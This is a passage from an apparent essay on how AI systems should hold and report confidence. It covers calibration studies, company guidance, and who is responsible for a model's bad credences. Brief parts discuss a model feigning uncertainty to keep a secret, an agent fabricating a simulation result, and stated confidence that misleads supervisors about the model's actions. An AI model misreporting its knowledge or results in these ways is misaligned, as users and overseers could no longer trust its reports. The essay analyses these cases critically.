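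Agolli's alternative is *Comparative Authority*. When an agent keeps a conclusion that it rejects in its self-assessment, it has a reason to investigate, and perhaps to qualify its report or delay acting on the conclusion. It should have to withdraw the conclusion only if there is evidence that requiring this would help it better separate sound from unsound reasoning among the conclusions it would otherwise keep. Developers should also let reliable information correct the self-assessment, without making it merely repeat the agent's conclusions.

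#### How far does the argument reach?

The mathematics is correct, but the case against the veto depends on the numbers chosen, as Agolli acknowledges. If the agent loses 1.5 points instead of one for keeping an unsound conclusion, it scores 27.5 without the veto and 36.5 with it. The signal also has to be very accurate. If it were present in 90% of sound cases and 10% of unsound ones, the agent would keep 90 sound conclusions and 90 unsound ones and score zero, the same as if it dropped everything.

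It is also unclear whether any current model works this way. Agolli notes that existing studies measure whether a model's answers are correct, not whether its reasoning is sound. Agolli also notes that none of these studies shows a suitable signal that guides a model's conclusions after a warning but is hidden from its self-assessment.

Some evidence points the other way. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions, judge its answers and then answer again. It accepted 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones, which implies that more than 80% of the answers it rejected were wrong. It then changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected, and following its self-assessment raised its overall accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%.

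The self-assessment also had access to the internal signal. Among wrong answers, the model's state just after answering predicted with a score of 0.958 which it would reject. The best combination of outward measures, such as stated confidence, scored 0.715. When the researchers disrupted the model's information about its answer, restoring this state partly restored its ability to detect errors. The state also weakly predicted which corrections would succeed (0.614, where 0.5 is chance), while the outward measures did not. Models may therefore have some useful information they don't report, but this experiment doesn't show the separation that Agolli's argument requires.

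Agolli proposes a direct test in which researchers change the signal while holding the warning fixed, and see whether the agent's conclusions change but its self-assessment does not. They then change the evaluator's record while holding the signal fixed, which should change the self-assessment but not the conclusions.

Requiring the agent to either keep or drop each conclusion also makes the conflict sharper than necessary. In the example, a developer with records of past cases could have the system report a credence of 97% for conclusions that both the signal and the self-assessment support, and 56% for those that only the signal supports. A veto would discard the second group, and a self-assessment that approved everything the agent kept would leave all 140 conclusions at 68%. Reporting the two credences preserves the information from both processes and lets someone who would lose more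 from an unsound conclusion require a higher credence before accepting one.

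## What should a model tell people about its confidence?

Suppose a language model answers 100 patients' questions about their medicines. Its internal confidence in each answer is 90%, but only 70 of the answers are right. When a patient asks how sure it is, the model could report its internal confidence, 90%, or how often it is right at that level of confidence, 70%. It could also give no number and advise her to ask a pharmacist before relying on the answer.

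There are three different norms for reporting confidence. Sincerity requires a system to state the confidence it has. Calibration requires that, for example, the claims it states with 70% confidence are true about 70% of the time. Decision relevance requires it to give people the information they need to choose well.

### When the norms conflict

Suppose 100 patients each receive an answer, and 70 of the answers are right. Acting on a right answer gains a patient 1 unit and acting on a wrong one loses her 4, so she should act only if the answer is more than 80% likely to be right. If the patients hear "90%", they all act and lose 50 units in total (70 gained, 120 lost). If they hear "70%", none of them acts, and they lose nothing. If acting on a wrong answer lost a patient only 1 unit, the threshold would be 50%, so the patients would act on either number and gain 40 units in total.

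The sincere report of 90% does harm when errors have serious consequences, but the underlying mistake is that the model's credence is too high. If the model could take its past accuracy into account, its credence should fall to 0.7, and "70%" would be both sincere and calibrated. A model usually has no record of how its past answers turned out, but its developers may have one and can use it to recalibrate the reports, so that patients see 70% instead of 90%. Weather services similarly correct known biases in their forecasting programs, and people don't consider the corrected forecasts dishonest.

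The correction helps patients but could mislead someone who supervises the model. Suppose the model also orders medicines by itself whenever its internal confidence is above 0.8. A supervisor who reads "70%" would expect it to stop and ask, but it will place the order because its internal confidence is 0.9. To predict what the model will do, the supervisor needs to know the internal figure.

The decision-relevant norm can favour a number that is neither sincere nor calibrated. If an anxious patient takes 10 points off any figure she hears, the model would have to tell her "80%" to leave her 70% confident. A model designed to get her to take the medicine could report any number high enough to persuade her. The norm is therefore safer for deciding what else to tell her, such as which doubts matter and how she could check them, than for choosing the number.

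### Does a model have to know what it asserts?

Most answers don't include a numerical credence. A model that outputs "You can take these two medicines together" appears to assert it outright. The philosopher Timothy Williamson defends the *knowledge norm of assertion*, the rule that one should assert something only if one knows it. Suppose a friend holds one of a million lottery tickets, and the draw has taken place but you haven't heard the result. You shouldn't tell her flatly that she has lost, even though your credence that she has lost is 0.999999. Williamson's explanation is that you don't know she has lost.

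Nobody can know something false, so a model that asserts all 100 answers without hedging breaks this norm at least 30 times. The other 70 answers may not count as knowledge either, since a process that is wrong 30% of the time is not very reliable. But the norm gives developers little guidance for training. They have to choose a credence above which the model answers without a hedge, and the lottery example suggests that no credence short of certainty is enough by itself to permit that.

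A hedged answer can describe either the model's confidence or the chance that the answer is right. If a model's internal confidence is 0.9, it can truthfully say "I am 90% sure", but its record is evidence against the claim "There is a 90% chance that this is right". Most patients would take the two sentences to mean the same thing. The philosopher Sarah Moss argues that probabilistic beliefs can themselves be knowledge, so the knowledge norm could also apply to the second sentence.

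Jennifer Lackey rejects the knowledge norm with the example of a teacher who believes in creationism on religious grounds but teaches evolution because she recognises that the evidence supports it. Lackey thinks the teacher's assertions are proper even though the teacher doesn't believe them. She holds that a speaker may assert a claim if it is reasonable to believe and the speaker asserts it partly for that reason. A model that reported 70% confidence while its internal confidence stayed at 90% would resemble this teacher, provided it based the 70% on evidence about its record.

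*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), the document in which the AI company Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave, distinguishes sincere from performative assertions. An assertion is performative if both sides know that it doesn't directly express the speaker's own view, as when a user asks for a persuasive essay. A model that plays an overconfident salesman at a user's request can therefore write "I'm 99% sure" without being dishonest. The distinction is useful even if models have no views of their own, because it marks which statements users may rely on.

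### Does the stated number match the internal one?

A model's reports can be reliably sincere only if they depend on its internal confidence. Several experiments on open models have found that stated and internal confidence are only weakly correlated. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause inside three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used separate prompts to have a model answer a question and to have it state how likely it was to answer correctly. They trained one probe to predict how often the model would be right over repeated attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state.

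In the Qwen model, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions, and the second explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence. But the probes relied on almost unrelated directions in the model's internal state, with a similarity that stayed below 0.04 on a scale where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. The model's stated confidence therefore reflected little of the information its internal state held about whether it would succeed.

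Miao and Ungar conclude that the models have the necessary knowledge but fail to read it out. That seems only partly right, because even a perfect readout of the first probe's signal would leave almost half of the variation in accuracy unexplained.

They also compared the direction that separates high from low stated confidence with the one that separates high from low accuracy. The similarity reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but −0.63 when it had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one response. The researchers attribute this to interference from reasoning, and suggest that the model mistakes effort for competence. However, the combined prompt asked for the confidence before the solution, and the researchers recorded the model's state at the end of the prompt, before it wrote anything. The written reasoning therefore cannot have caused the reversal, though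 preparing to solve the problem might have.

#### Correcting the report from outside

Miao and Ungar then tried *steering*, adding a chosen pattern to a model's internal state as it runs. On mathematics problems, steering could move the Llama model's average stated confidence from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%. To calibrate the model, they used a probe to estimate its chance of solving each problem, adjusted the estimate using results on other problems, and steered the model towards stating the adjusted number. They compared the average of 50 stated confidences with the share of 50 separate attempts that succeeded.

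| Model | Calibration error | Average gap on a single problem |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 → 0.037 | 20 → 11 points |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 → 0.033 | 40 → 9 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 → 0.107 | 37 → 12 points |

Calibration error fell by a factor of 3.4 to 10.6. The remaining gap of about ten points on a typical problem matters more to someone who asks only one question.

It is less clear that steering made the models sincere. Steering aimed for calibration, and its target was the probe's estimate corrected against actual results, so it would turn an internal 0.9 into a stated 70% if the results supported that. A developer who has the probe could also show users its estimate directly, without steering the model or sampling its confidence 50 times. The experiment is more useful as evidence that a model's stated confidence responds to an identifiable part of its internal state.

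#### Training the model to report

Training can also improve a model's reports, but the choice of examples matters. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) studied Gemma 3 4B, which stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions. Its stated confidence scored only 0.554 at separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance, while a probe of its internal state scored 0.805. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each training question and trained the model to state a confidence based on how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

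Cacioli's preregistered plan failed. It used only training questions where the model's most common answer was right, so almost every example had high confidence, and the model learned to state high confidence regardless. The score fell to 0.509. When Cacioli restored the questions the model got wrong, the score rose to 0.774. Shuffling the confidence levels among the training questions gave a score of 0.501, so the improvement depended on the levels and not just on practice with the format. The second version needs replication because Cacioli devised it after the first had failed.

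The successful version almost always stated its confidence as either 95% or 5%. Its answers were right 77% of the time when it stated 95%, and 22% when it stated 5%. A user who knows this record can convert the stated numbers to these rates without losing information, but a new user who takes "95%" literally will trust the model too much. The model's accuracy on trivia also fell by 7.5 percentage points. Accuracy fell by almost the same amount in the failed version, which trained only on right answers, so training on wrong answers is not the obvious cause.

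Training on a proper score can produce a wider range of confidence levels. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues described earlier, the share of wrong answers the model gave with confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

They also trained a model to flag doubts before it reached an answer, by writing a marker in its reasoning when a step seemed unreliable. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and earned 0 with it. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, using the marker earns more on average when

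3.5*p* > 5*p* − 2(1 − *p*),

which is when *p* is below 4/7, or about 57%. The marker therefore works as a decision-relevant report. It tells other software that the chance of success has fallen below a threshold, while there is still time to look something up.

With a probe deciding which markers to act on, the trained system triggered a search for 576 of its 653 wrong answers (88%), compared with 128 of 848 (15%) before training. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5% on six sets of factual questions. Some of that gain may come from better formatting, because the trained model almost always ended with a clearly marked answer, while the original did so 59% of the time.

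#### The same answer, asked about differently

More capable models can report useful confidence without special training. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi et al., 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on trivia questions, with each model stating its confidence in every answer. On the 99 questions the researchers kept, Claude got 91 right and DeepSeek 90. Claude's Brier score was 0.049 and DeepSeek's was 0.042, where lower is better. If each model had always stated its overall accuracy, the scores would have been 0.074 and 0.083, so the stated confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. These figures are rough because each model made only eight or nine errors.

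Besides the problem of sample size, the answer key contained errors. It credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles and marked the correct answer, eight, as wrong. A mistake like this makes justified high confidence look like overconfidence. When Meyer and colleagues corrected such errors and dropped one disputed question, DeepSeek's measured accuracy rose from 86% to 91%.

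Comparing a model's confidence with the correct answers tests its calibration, not its sincerity. Another part of the study bears on sincerity, although the researchers could not see inside the models. They kept each answer fixed and asked about it in different ways, such as asking for the chance that it was wrong and subtracting that from 100%. The confidence changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold. A patient who acts only above 80% could therefore make a different choice because of how she phrased her question. If a model has a single credence in an answer, at most one of two different numbers can state it accurately.

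The researchers also had DeepSeek write 100 biographical claims and state its confidence in each. Its confidence averaged 92% for claims that Wikipedia supported and 83% for the five that Wikipedia contradicted. The gap is uncertain because so few claims were contradicted, but 83% is far too high for false statements.

### What readers take from an answer

A model can state its confidence accurately and still leave a reader with the wrong idea. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an invasion of Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed on the wording.

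Readers can misinterpret probability phrases even when the phrases are defined for them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) found that readers of its statements typically gave the phrase a much lower probability, even with the definitions available. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when each sentence included the numbers next to the words.

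Vague words also discard information. Suppose a model writes "I think" before 100 answers. Its credence is 0.9 in half of them and 0.6 in the other half, and both credences are calibrated. A patient who knows the model's record will read "I think" as 75%. If her threshold is 80%, she will act on none of the answers. If the model had reported its credences as numbers, she could have acted on just the 0.9 answers and gained 25 units under the earlier payoffs.

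A figure such as 87% looks exact, but rewording the question may move it by several points. Meyer and colleagues warn that people may trust precise numbers too much, even when the numbers are well calibrated on average. Rounding to "about 85%" would help, and so would adding a reason for the uncertainty, such as "but I don't know your kidney function", so the patient knows what to check.

Readers also judge confidence by features other than a stated probability. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) gave people answers and explanations written by models and asked how likely the answers were to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the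 model's internal confidence, people's estimates came closer to that confidence, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Whether a hedge is in the first person can also matter. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions and showed them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When those answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people were less likely to agree with the system and answered more accurately themselves. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that the researchers could not distinguish from chance.

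#### Rewarding the reader's forecast

If the reader's understanding is what matters, developers can train a model to improve it. Band and colleagues did this in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024). They first taught a model to include statements such as "I estimate a 30% chance" in longer texts. Another language model, standing in for the reader, used each text to assign probabilities to answers to related questions. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the first model when those probabilities scored well.

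This method can teach a model which doubts matter in a long text, since a hedge about an irrelevant detail doesn't improve the reader's forecasts. But it also trains the model to write for one particular reader. If the simulated reader took ten points off every stated probability, the model would score best by adding ten points, as it did for the anxious patient. Real people who took the numbers literally would then be overconfident. Developers who train a model this way should also check its stated probabilities directly and test the texts on people.

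### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI publish different guidance on how their models should handle uncertainty. In Anthropic's constitution, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to have "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning", even where this conflicts with the position of an official body. This is mainly the evidential standard, despite the word "calibrated", because it concerns what supports a claim rather than how often similar claims prove true. They also ask Claude not to convey beliefs with "more or less confidence than it actually has", which is the sincerity norm.

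Together, these requirements mean that the model that is 90% confident but right 70% of the time should lower its credence, if evidence of its record is available, and then report the lower credence. Reporting 70% while remaining 90% confident would meet neither requirement.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) asks models to express doubt when this "would (or should) influence the user's behavior", with more caution when a wrong answer could do serious harm. This applies the decision-relevant standard to reports. The words "or should" cover a patient who would ignore a warning that ought to change her mind. The stakes affect how prominently the model expresses doubt, but not its credence.

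By default, OpenAI wants models to express this doubt in ordinary language, such as "I think" or "It might be", and to give percentages only when a user or developer asks for them. This makes conversation more natural, but it exposes users to the ambiguity Kent described. For uncertain quantities, the model should use round numbers or ranges. For example, when asked how many species went extinct in the last ice age, it may answer "100-150 species" but not "127 species".

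#### What a ranking leaves open

OpenAI also ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In one example, a user asks for the code that a standard program computes from the word "hello". OpenAI considers it a minor flaw to add "If I remember correctly" to the right code, because the code appears widely online and the model can be expected to know it. For a less common word, the model should recommend a tool instead of guessing.

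A ranking doesn't determine when a model should hedge. The table shows three sets of scores that all follow OpenAI's order and give zero for not answering. For each set, it lists the policy with the highest average score.

| Confident right | Hedged right | Hedged wrong | Confident wrong | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −2 | Hedge between 45% and 79%, answer confidently above that |
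| 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −10 | Hedge between 10% and 99%, answer confidently above that |
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −1 | Never hedge, and answer confidently above 50% |

Under the third set of scores, a hedge removes most of the value of a right answer but barely reduces the harm of a wrong one, so it is never worthwhile. Someone therefore has to decide how much value a hedge removes and how much harm it prevents.

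Even with scores in place, the decision-relevant standard for reports works only if the model's internal confidence is already calibrated. Under the first set of scores, a model with an internal confidence of 0.9 would answer without a hedge. If such answers are right only 70% of the time, the model earns an average of 0.10 points per answer, while hedging every answer would have earned 0.27.

Both companies also warn against too much hedging. Askell and Carlsmith use the term "epistemic cowardice" for deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy or to placate people. OpenAI considers it a violation if a model answers a question about a company's motives by saying only that everything is speculation, when it could have reported what is known.

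#### When "I don't know" is not a report

The documents differ more sharply on whether a model may feign uncertainty. In one *Model Spec* example, a developer instructs a product built on GPT-4 to tell users that it doesn't know whether it uses GPT-4. OpenAI accepts the reply "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred," but notes that developers who use outputs to mislead people may break its usage policies. If a direct answer would reveal dangerous information, the model should also reply as though it lacked that information.

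Askell and Carlsmith allow Claude to adopt a product's persona, withhold information, and avoid confirming or denying which model it is, but not to deny directly that it is Claude. Declining to answer fits the sincerity norm better than pretending to be unsure, because it keeps a secret without making a false statement about what the model knows. Under OpenAI's rule, researchers measuring how often "I'm not sure" reflects real uncertainty would have to exclude conversations in which the model had information to keep secret.

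#### How well do models follow the guidance?

Neither company presents its document as a description of what its models already do. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the constitution's ideals. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how closely OpenAI's models followed the *Model Spec* as a whole. They wrote 596 short test conversations covering 225 requirements, and GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

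These percentages give little information about uncertainty specifically, because the test averages fewer than three conversations per requirement. Guo and Wolfe add that it uses simple, everyday requests and doesn't weight the requirements by importance. OpenAI has since changed the guidance. An August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026).

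A grader who reads one reply can see whether it contains a hedge, but not whether the model hedges more on questions it is likely to get wrong. Testing that requires many questions with known answers. If answers that begin with "I think" are right as often as answers without a hedge, the phrase doesn't help users judge which answers are more likely to be right.

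## Who is responsible for a model's credence?

Suppose a clinic's software displays "low risk" for a feverish patient, the doctor sends her home, and she becomes seriously ill with an infection. If the credence behind the message was unreasonable, the patient may want to know who is to blame for it. The obvious person to blame for a human's unreasonable belief is the believer, as Clifford blamed his shipowner, though philosophers disagree about whether people are responsible even for their own beliefs.

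### Responsibility without choice

The doubt about whether we are responsible for our beliefs arises because we don't choose them at will. The philosopher William Alston asked whether you could start believing that the United States is still a British colony if someone offered you $500 million. You could say it, or act as if it were true, but you couldn't make yourself believe it. Ma and Valton set out an argument that philosophers often build on this fact: a person is responsible for a belief only if they can choose whether to hold it, and nobody can, so nobody is responsible for their beliefs.

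One reply is that responsibility for a belief depends on whether the believer can respond to reasons, not on whether they chose the belief. Conor McHugh defends a view of this kind. If the shipowner saw rotten planks, he could come to doubt his ship without deciding to, because he can recognise rot as a reason for doubt. If a drug had made him believe that the ship was sound, and no evidence could change his mind, we wouldn't blame him for the belief.

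Other philosophers, including Rik Peels, emphasise people's influence over how their beliefs arise. The shipowner couldn't choose what to believe about his ship, but he could have ordered an inspection. This fits Clifford's complaint against him. However, this view seems to excuse someone who inquires carefully and then draws a foolish conclusion. Responsiveness to reasons better explains why that person is responsible, because they had what they needed to see the mistake.

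A classifier hardly meets either condition. Its output changes with the blood test, but it can't respond to a reason it has no input for, such as the news that infections are rarer at this clinic, and it can't order another test. A language model can respond to such news in its prompt, and an agent built on one can search for documents or run code. An agent that made up a simulation result when it could have run the simulation would fail in much the way the shipowner did.

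Advanced agents may therefore meet weak versions of both conditions, but it is unclear what holding them responsible would involve. We expect a responsible person to accept blame, apologise and perhaps pay compensation. Developers can retrain or withdraw a faulty model, but a manufacturer can do much the same with a faulty thermometer, which is not responsible for its errors. Blaming the model could also distract from the people who could have prevented the error.

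Ma and Valton generally hold designers and deployers responsible for present systems, but they suggest that future systems might be more responsible for their beliefs than people are. People can plead limited memory and time, or a lack of control over what they believe. A future system might have far more memory, and it might be able to delete stored information, which people can't do at will. But lacking these two excuses isn't enough to make a system responsible, since nobody blames a pocket calculator for a wrong sum even though it had enough time. Deleting information is also a doubtful sign of responsible belief, because an agent that deleted unwelcome evidence would be repeating the shipowner's fault.

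### Can a score wrong the person it describes?

Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder argue that a belief can wrong the person it is about, which they call *doxastic wronging*. In one of their examples, a person who has struggled with alcohol has been sober for eight months. At a reception, another guest spills wine on the person's sleeve. When the person gets home, their spouse smells the wine and concludes that they have been drinking. Basu and Schroeder think the belief itself wrongs the person, even though the smell is evidence for it.

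The argument that beliefs can wrong people, as Ma and Valton present it, has two premises. The first is that you owe someone an apology if and only if you have wronged them. The second is that people owe apologies for prejudiced or hurtful beliefs, even those they never express or act on. It follows from these premises that such beliefs wrong people. Ma and Valton observe that the argument rests on intuitions, and that the people they have asked are divided.

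Ma and Valton are divided about COMPAS, the risk program at the centre of the dispute over group error rates. It gave a score of 8 to Brisha Borden, a Black woman whose record consisted of four juvenile misdemeanours, and a 3 to Vernon Prater, a white man whose record included two armed robberies and one attempted armed robbery. (The scores run from 1 to 10 and rank defendants against a reference group, so an 8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of reoffending.) Ma and Valton imagine a judge who adopts the program's belief about Borden and gives her a longer sentence. They agree that the unjust sentence wrongs her. One of them also finds it very intuitive that the score had already wronged her, while the other doesn't find it intuitive that the score wrongs her if nobody ever acts on it or learns of it.

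Two people's scores can't show that a program is biased, but they can illustrate the moral question. Someone who thinks that only acts and their effects wrong people can explain the spouse's case without doxastic wronging, the idea that a belief can itself wrong someone. The sober partner suffers from the spouse's look, from not being asked what happened, and from how the spouse may behave for weeks afterwards. It is hard to imagine a marriage in which the belief has none of these effects, but a program's score can have none if the program deletes it before anyone sees it.

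Testing for bias gives a reason to side with the more sceptical author. To find out whether a program treats Black defendants unfairly, researchers have to run it on thousands of old cases and produce the scores they are worried about. If each unseen score wronged someone, the test would wrong many people to protect others. It is more plausible that the test wrongs nobody. A defender of doxastic wronging can reply that spouses owe each other a kind of trust that a program doesn't owe a defendant, but this supports doxastic wronging between people and gives little reason to extend it to software.

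Borden could still object before any judge saw her score. COMPAS uses information such as whether a defendant's relatives have been in prison and how many of the defendant's acquaintances take illegal drugs. Choosing to rate her by other people's conduct is an act, so the people who made that choice can be held responsible for it.

### Beliefs a system might owe

If a belief can wrong someone, failing to hold a belief might wrong them too. Ma and Valton give the example of programs that help social workers decide which reports of child or domestic abuse are most urgent. Such a program might owe it to a child to raise its credence that the child is telling the truth, or to require less evidence before believing the child than before believing the alleged abuser. Ma and Valton don't say which of these it owes, if either, because they think the answer depends on the case.

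Raising a credence and lowering the threshold for acting on it have different consequences. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.4 that a child has suffered abuse, and failing to visit an abused child does nine times as much harm as a needless visit. A social worker should then visit whenever the probability of abuse is above 0.1. This threshold already justifies a visit at 0.4, so raising the credence to 0.6 would not protect the child any further. But it could mislead a court that removes children from their homes only when abuse is more likely than not.

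Raising the credence is right if the program gives children's reports too little weight. This could happen if the program learned from the records of caseworkers who dismissed such reports. The correction would then bring the credence closer to what the evidence supports, so the evidential standard already requires it.

Ma and Valton also imagine a program that provides therapy to a patient with low self-esteem. They suggest that it might owe the patient the belief that they can go on to live a happy life, even without evidence. As in James's example of the new acquaintance, holding the belief might help make it true. But a program can encourage a patient without having an inflated credence in their recovery. An inflated credence could also be dangerous if the program has to recognise when the patient is getting worse.

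A more modest suggestion is that people are entitled to more thorough reasoning from AI systems than from one another. We don't expect a doctor to work out every consequence of what she knows, but a program with far more memory could reasonably be required to check a new prescription against every medicine the patient takes. In practice, its developers would have to meet that requirement.

### Tracing one bad probability

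Suppose the patient the doctor sent home was 84 and had only a mild fever. Among such patients, 12% have an infection, but the software estimated her probability of infection at 4%.

Most of the error came from the labels, the recorded outcomes from which the model learned. The records counted patients as infected only if a laboratory test had found an infection, and doctors had tested only half of the infected patients over 80, so the recorded rate for this group was 6%. Training minimised the loss, a penalty averaged over all patients, and patients over 80 were so rare that the model fitted them badly and predicted only two thirds of their recorded rate.

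The hospital that runs the clinic used its usual treatment threshold of 10%, which is right when a missed infection does nine times as much harm as needless treatment. For patients over 80 the ratio is 19 to one, so their threshold should have been 5%. The table shows what would have happened if people had corrected some of these mistakes.

| Corrected | Model's probability | Threshold | Treated? |
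|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 10% | No |
| Labels only | 8% | 10% | No |
| Loss only | 6% | 10% | No |
| Threshold only | 4% | 5% | No |
| Labels and loss | 12% | 10% | Yes |
| Labels and threshold | 8% | 5% | Yes |
| Loss and threshold | 6% | 5% | Yes |

Correcting any two of the mistakes would have led to treatment, but correcting only one would not. Each team can truthfully say that correcting its own mistake would have changed nothing. This is a poor defence, because it would excuse all of them for a harm they caused together. Clifford's shipowner was guilty whether or not his ship sank, and each team is likewise responsible for what it failed to check, whatever the others did.

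Two more people could have prevented the harm without correcting the model. The designer of the display replaced "4%" with "low risk" and left out a warning that the data included few patients over 80. The doctor noticed that the patient was confused, which the software could not record, but she trusted the message.

| Who chose | What they could have known | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
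| Data and labels | Doctors had not tested every patient | Test a random sample of patients |
| Loss | The model gave 4% where the records showed 6% | Improve the fit for older patients, or report the gap |
| Threshold | Missed infections do more harm at 84 | Use 5% for patients over 80 |
| Wording | "Low risk" hid the number and the thin data | Show both |
| Use | The patient was confused | Order a blood test |

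Somebody also needs to check the system as a whole. For 500 patients like this one, the model would predict 20 infections when there were actually 60. The hospital's ordinary records would show only about 30, because doctors would still test only half of the infected patients. To find the true number, the hospital would have to test all 500. None of the five people in the table had this job, and the hospital's managers are responsible for not giving it to anyone.

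### Is anything left over?

Grindrod (2019), in *Computational Beliefs*, argues that beliefs people take from learning algorithms create "epistemic responsibility gaps". One example is a driver who learns from Google Maps that there is a traffic jam. In the past, the driver would have relied on a chain of reports that began with somebody who had seen the road. Google Maps instead estimates the traffic from the movements of many phones. Nobody at Google may ever have believed that this road had a jam, so there may be no earlier believer the driver could ask for reasons.

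The responsibility gap is real for a single estimate, but narrower for the process that produced it. Google's engineers can answer for how they tested the method and how often it fails, even if none of them considered this road. Likewise, the people who built the infection model can answer for the choices that led to its 4% estimate for this patient, though they didn't choose the number itself.

Sometimes everyone involved takes reasonable care and the model still fails, perhaps because a new strain of the disease produces unusual symptoms. Nobody may be to blame in such a case, just as when a careful doctor makes an unavoidable mistake. The hospital can still owe the patient an explanation, and the law can require it to pay compensation without proof of fault. The hospital also has to act on what it learns, because the same failure would then be foreseeable.

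### When should a user defer?

Babushkina's *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe* distinguishes responsibility *in* making a decision from responsibility *for* its results. Suppose you must decide whether to adopt an animal you can't see. A program with a high advertised success rate examines a photograph and reports that the animal is probably a dog. Unknown to you, the program recognises wolves by the snow in the background, because every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow. If you ask only who would be to blame for the animal biting your child, you may do nothing to prevent the bite. Babushkina argues that you have a duty to evaluate the output as a reason before acting on it.

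This duty can reasonably require users to ask whether anyone has tested the program on photographs of wolves without snow, but not to understand a neural network. A doctor who sees 30 patients a day can't investigate even that much each time, so her hospital has to do it before it buys the system.

There is a strong case for deferring to a system with a good record. Suppose a model is right about 90% of patients and a doctor about 80%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree about 26% of patients, and the model will be right in 69% of those disagreements. If the doctor always follows her own judgement, she will be ten percentage points less accurate than if she always deferred to the model. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) considers the view that users should therefore replace their own reasons with the output of a proven system.

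Lange rejects this view because even a very reliable system can lack evidence that the user has. An opaque system also shows no hesitation that might warn the user of a mistake. Lange proposes that users defer by default to a system with a proven advantage, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four circumstances:

- the question lies outside the area for which people have validated the system;
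- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has relevant evidence that the system probably didn't consider.

The 84-year-old's confusion was evidence of the last kind, so the doctor should not simply have deferred. The lack of data on patients over 80 was another reason for caution, but the display did not show it. The doctor is therefore more to blame for ignoring the confusion than for overlooking the lack of data.

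Lange's rule doesn't determine what she should have believed instead. If confusion is four times as likely in infected patients as in uninfected ones with otherwise similar records, it raises the model's 4% to about 14%, which is enough to justify treatment. Updating the model's figure in this way fits Lange's broader view that users should weigh a system's output together with their own reasons, and it avoids an all-or-nothing choice about whether to defer. The result is still too low because of the model's error, since the correct starting point of 12% would have led to about 35%.

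Lange hopes that watching for exceptions will also maintain experts' skills. That may be optimistic if exceptions are rare, because a doctor who agrees with the model 99 times in 100 gets little practice in forming her own estimate. A hospital could ask doctors to record an estimate before they see the model's. Lange thinks few current systems deserve default deference, although some medical-imaging systems with a narrow purpose and rigorous clinical validation come close.

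Users also have less control over their beliefs when AI shapes what they see. *AI and Epistemic Agency* (Coeckelbergh, 2025) discusses Claire, who grew up among racists and later learns that science doesn't support their views. She remains free to change her mind, but AI can make this harder by targeting her with propaganda, showing her only people who agree with her, or presenting a correlation between skin colour and success as an explanation. If responsibility for belief depends on control over inquiry, the people who design and exploit such systems share responsibility for what Claire goes on to believe.

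### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on *providers*, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and on *deployers*, such as hospitals, who use them. The strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems. Article 15 requires such a system to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy". The provider must declare that level in the instructions for use and say how it measured it. Recital 74, which explains the requirement, ties the appropriate level to the system's purpose and the state of the art.

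Article 15 doesn't specify a required level of accuracy or how to measure it. A provider might therefore declare only the share of yes-or-no predictions that were correct. A doctor couldn't learn from this how often patients given a 4% probability of infection are actually infected. Article 13 may require more. Under it, the instructions must describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. They must also cover the system's performance for specific groups when appropriate and, where applicable, help deployers interpret its output. A hospital could argue that nobody can interpret a probability properly without knowing how well calibrated it is.

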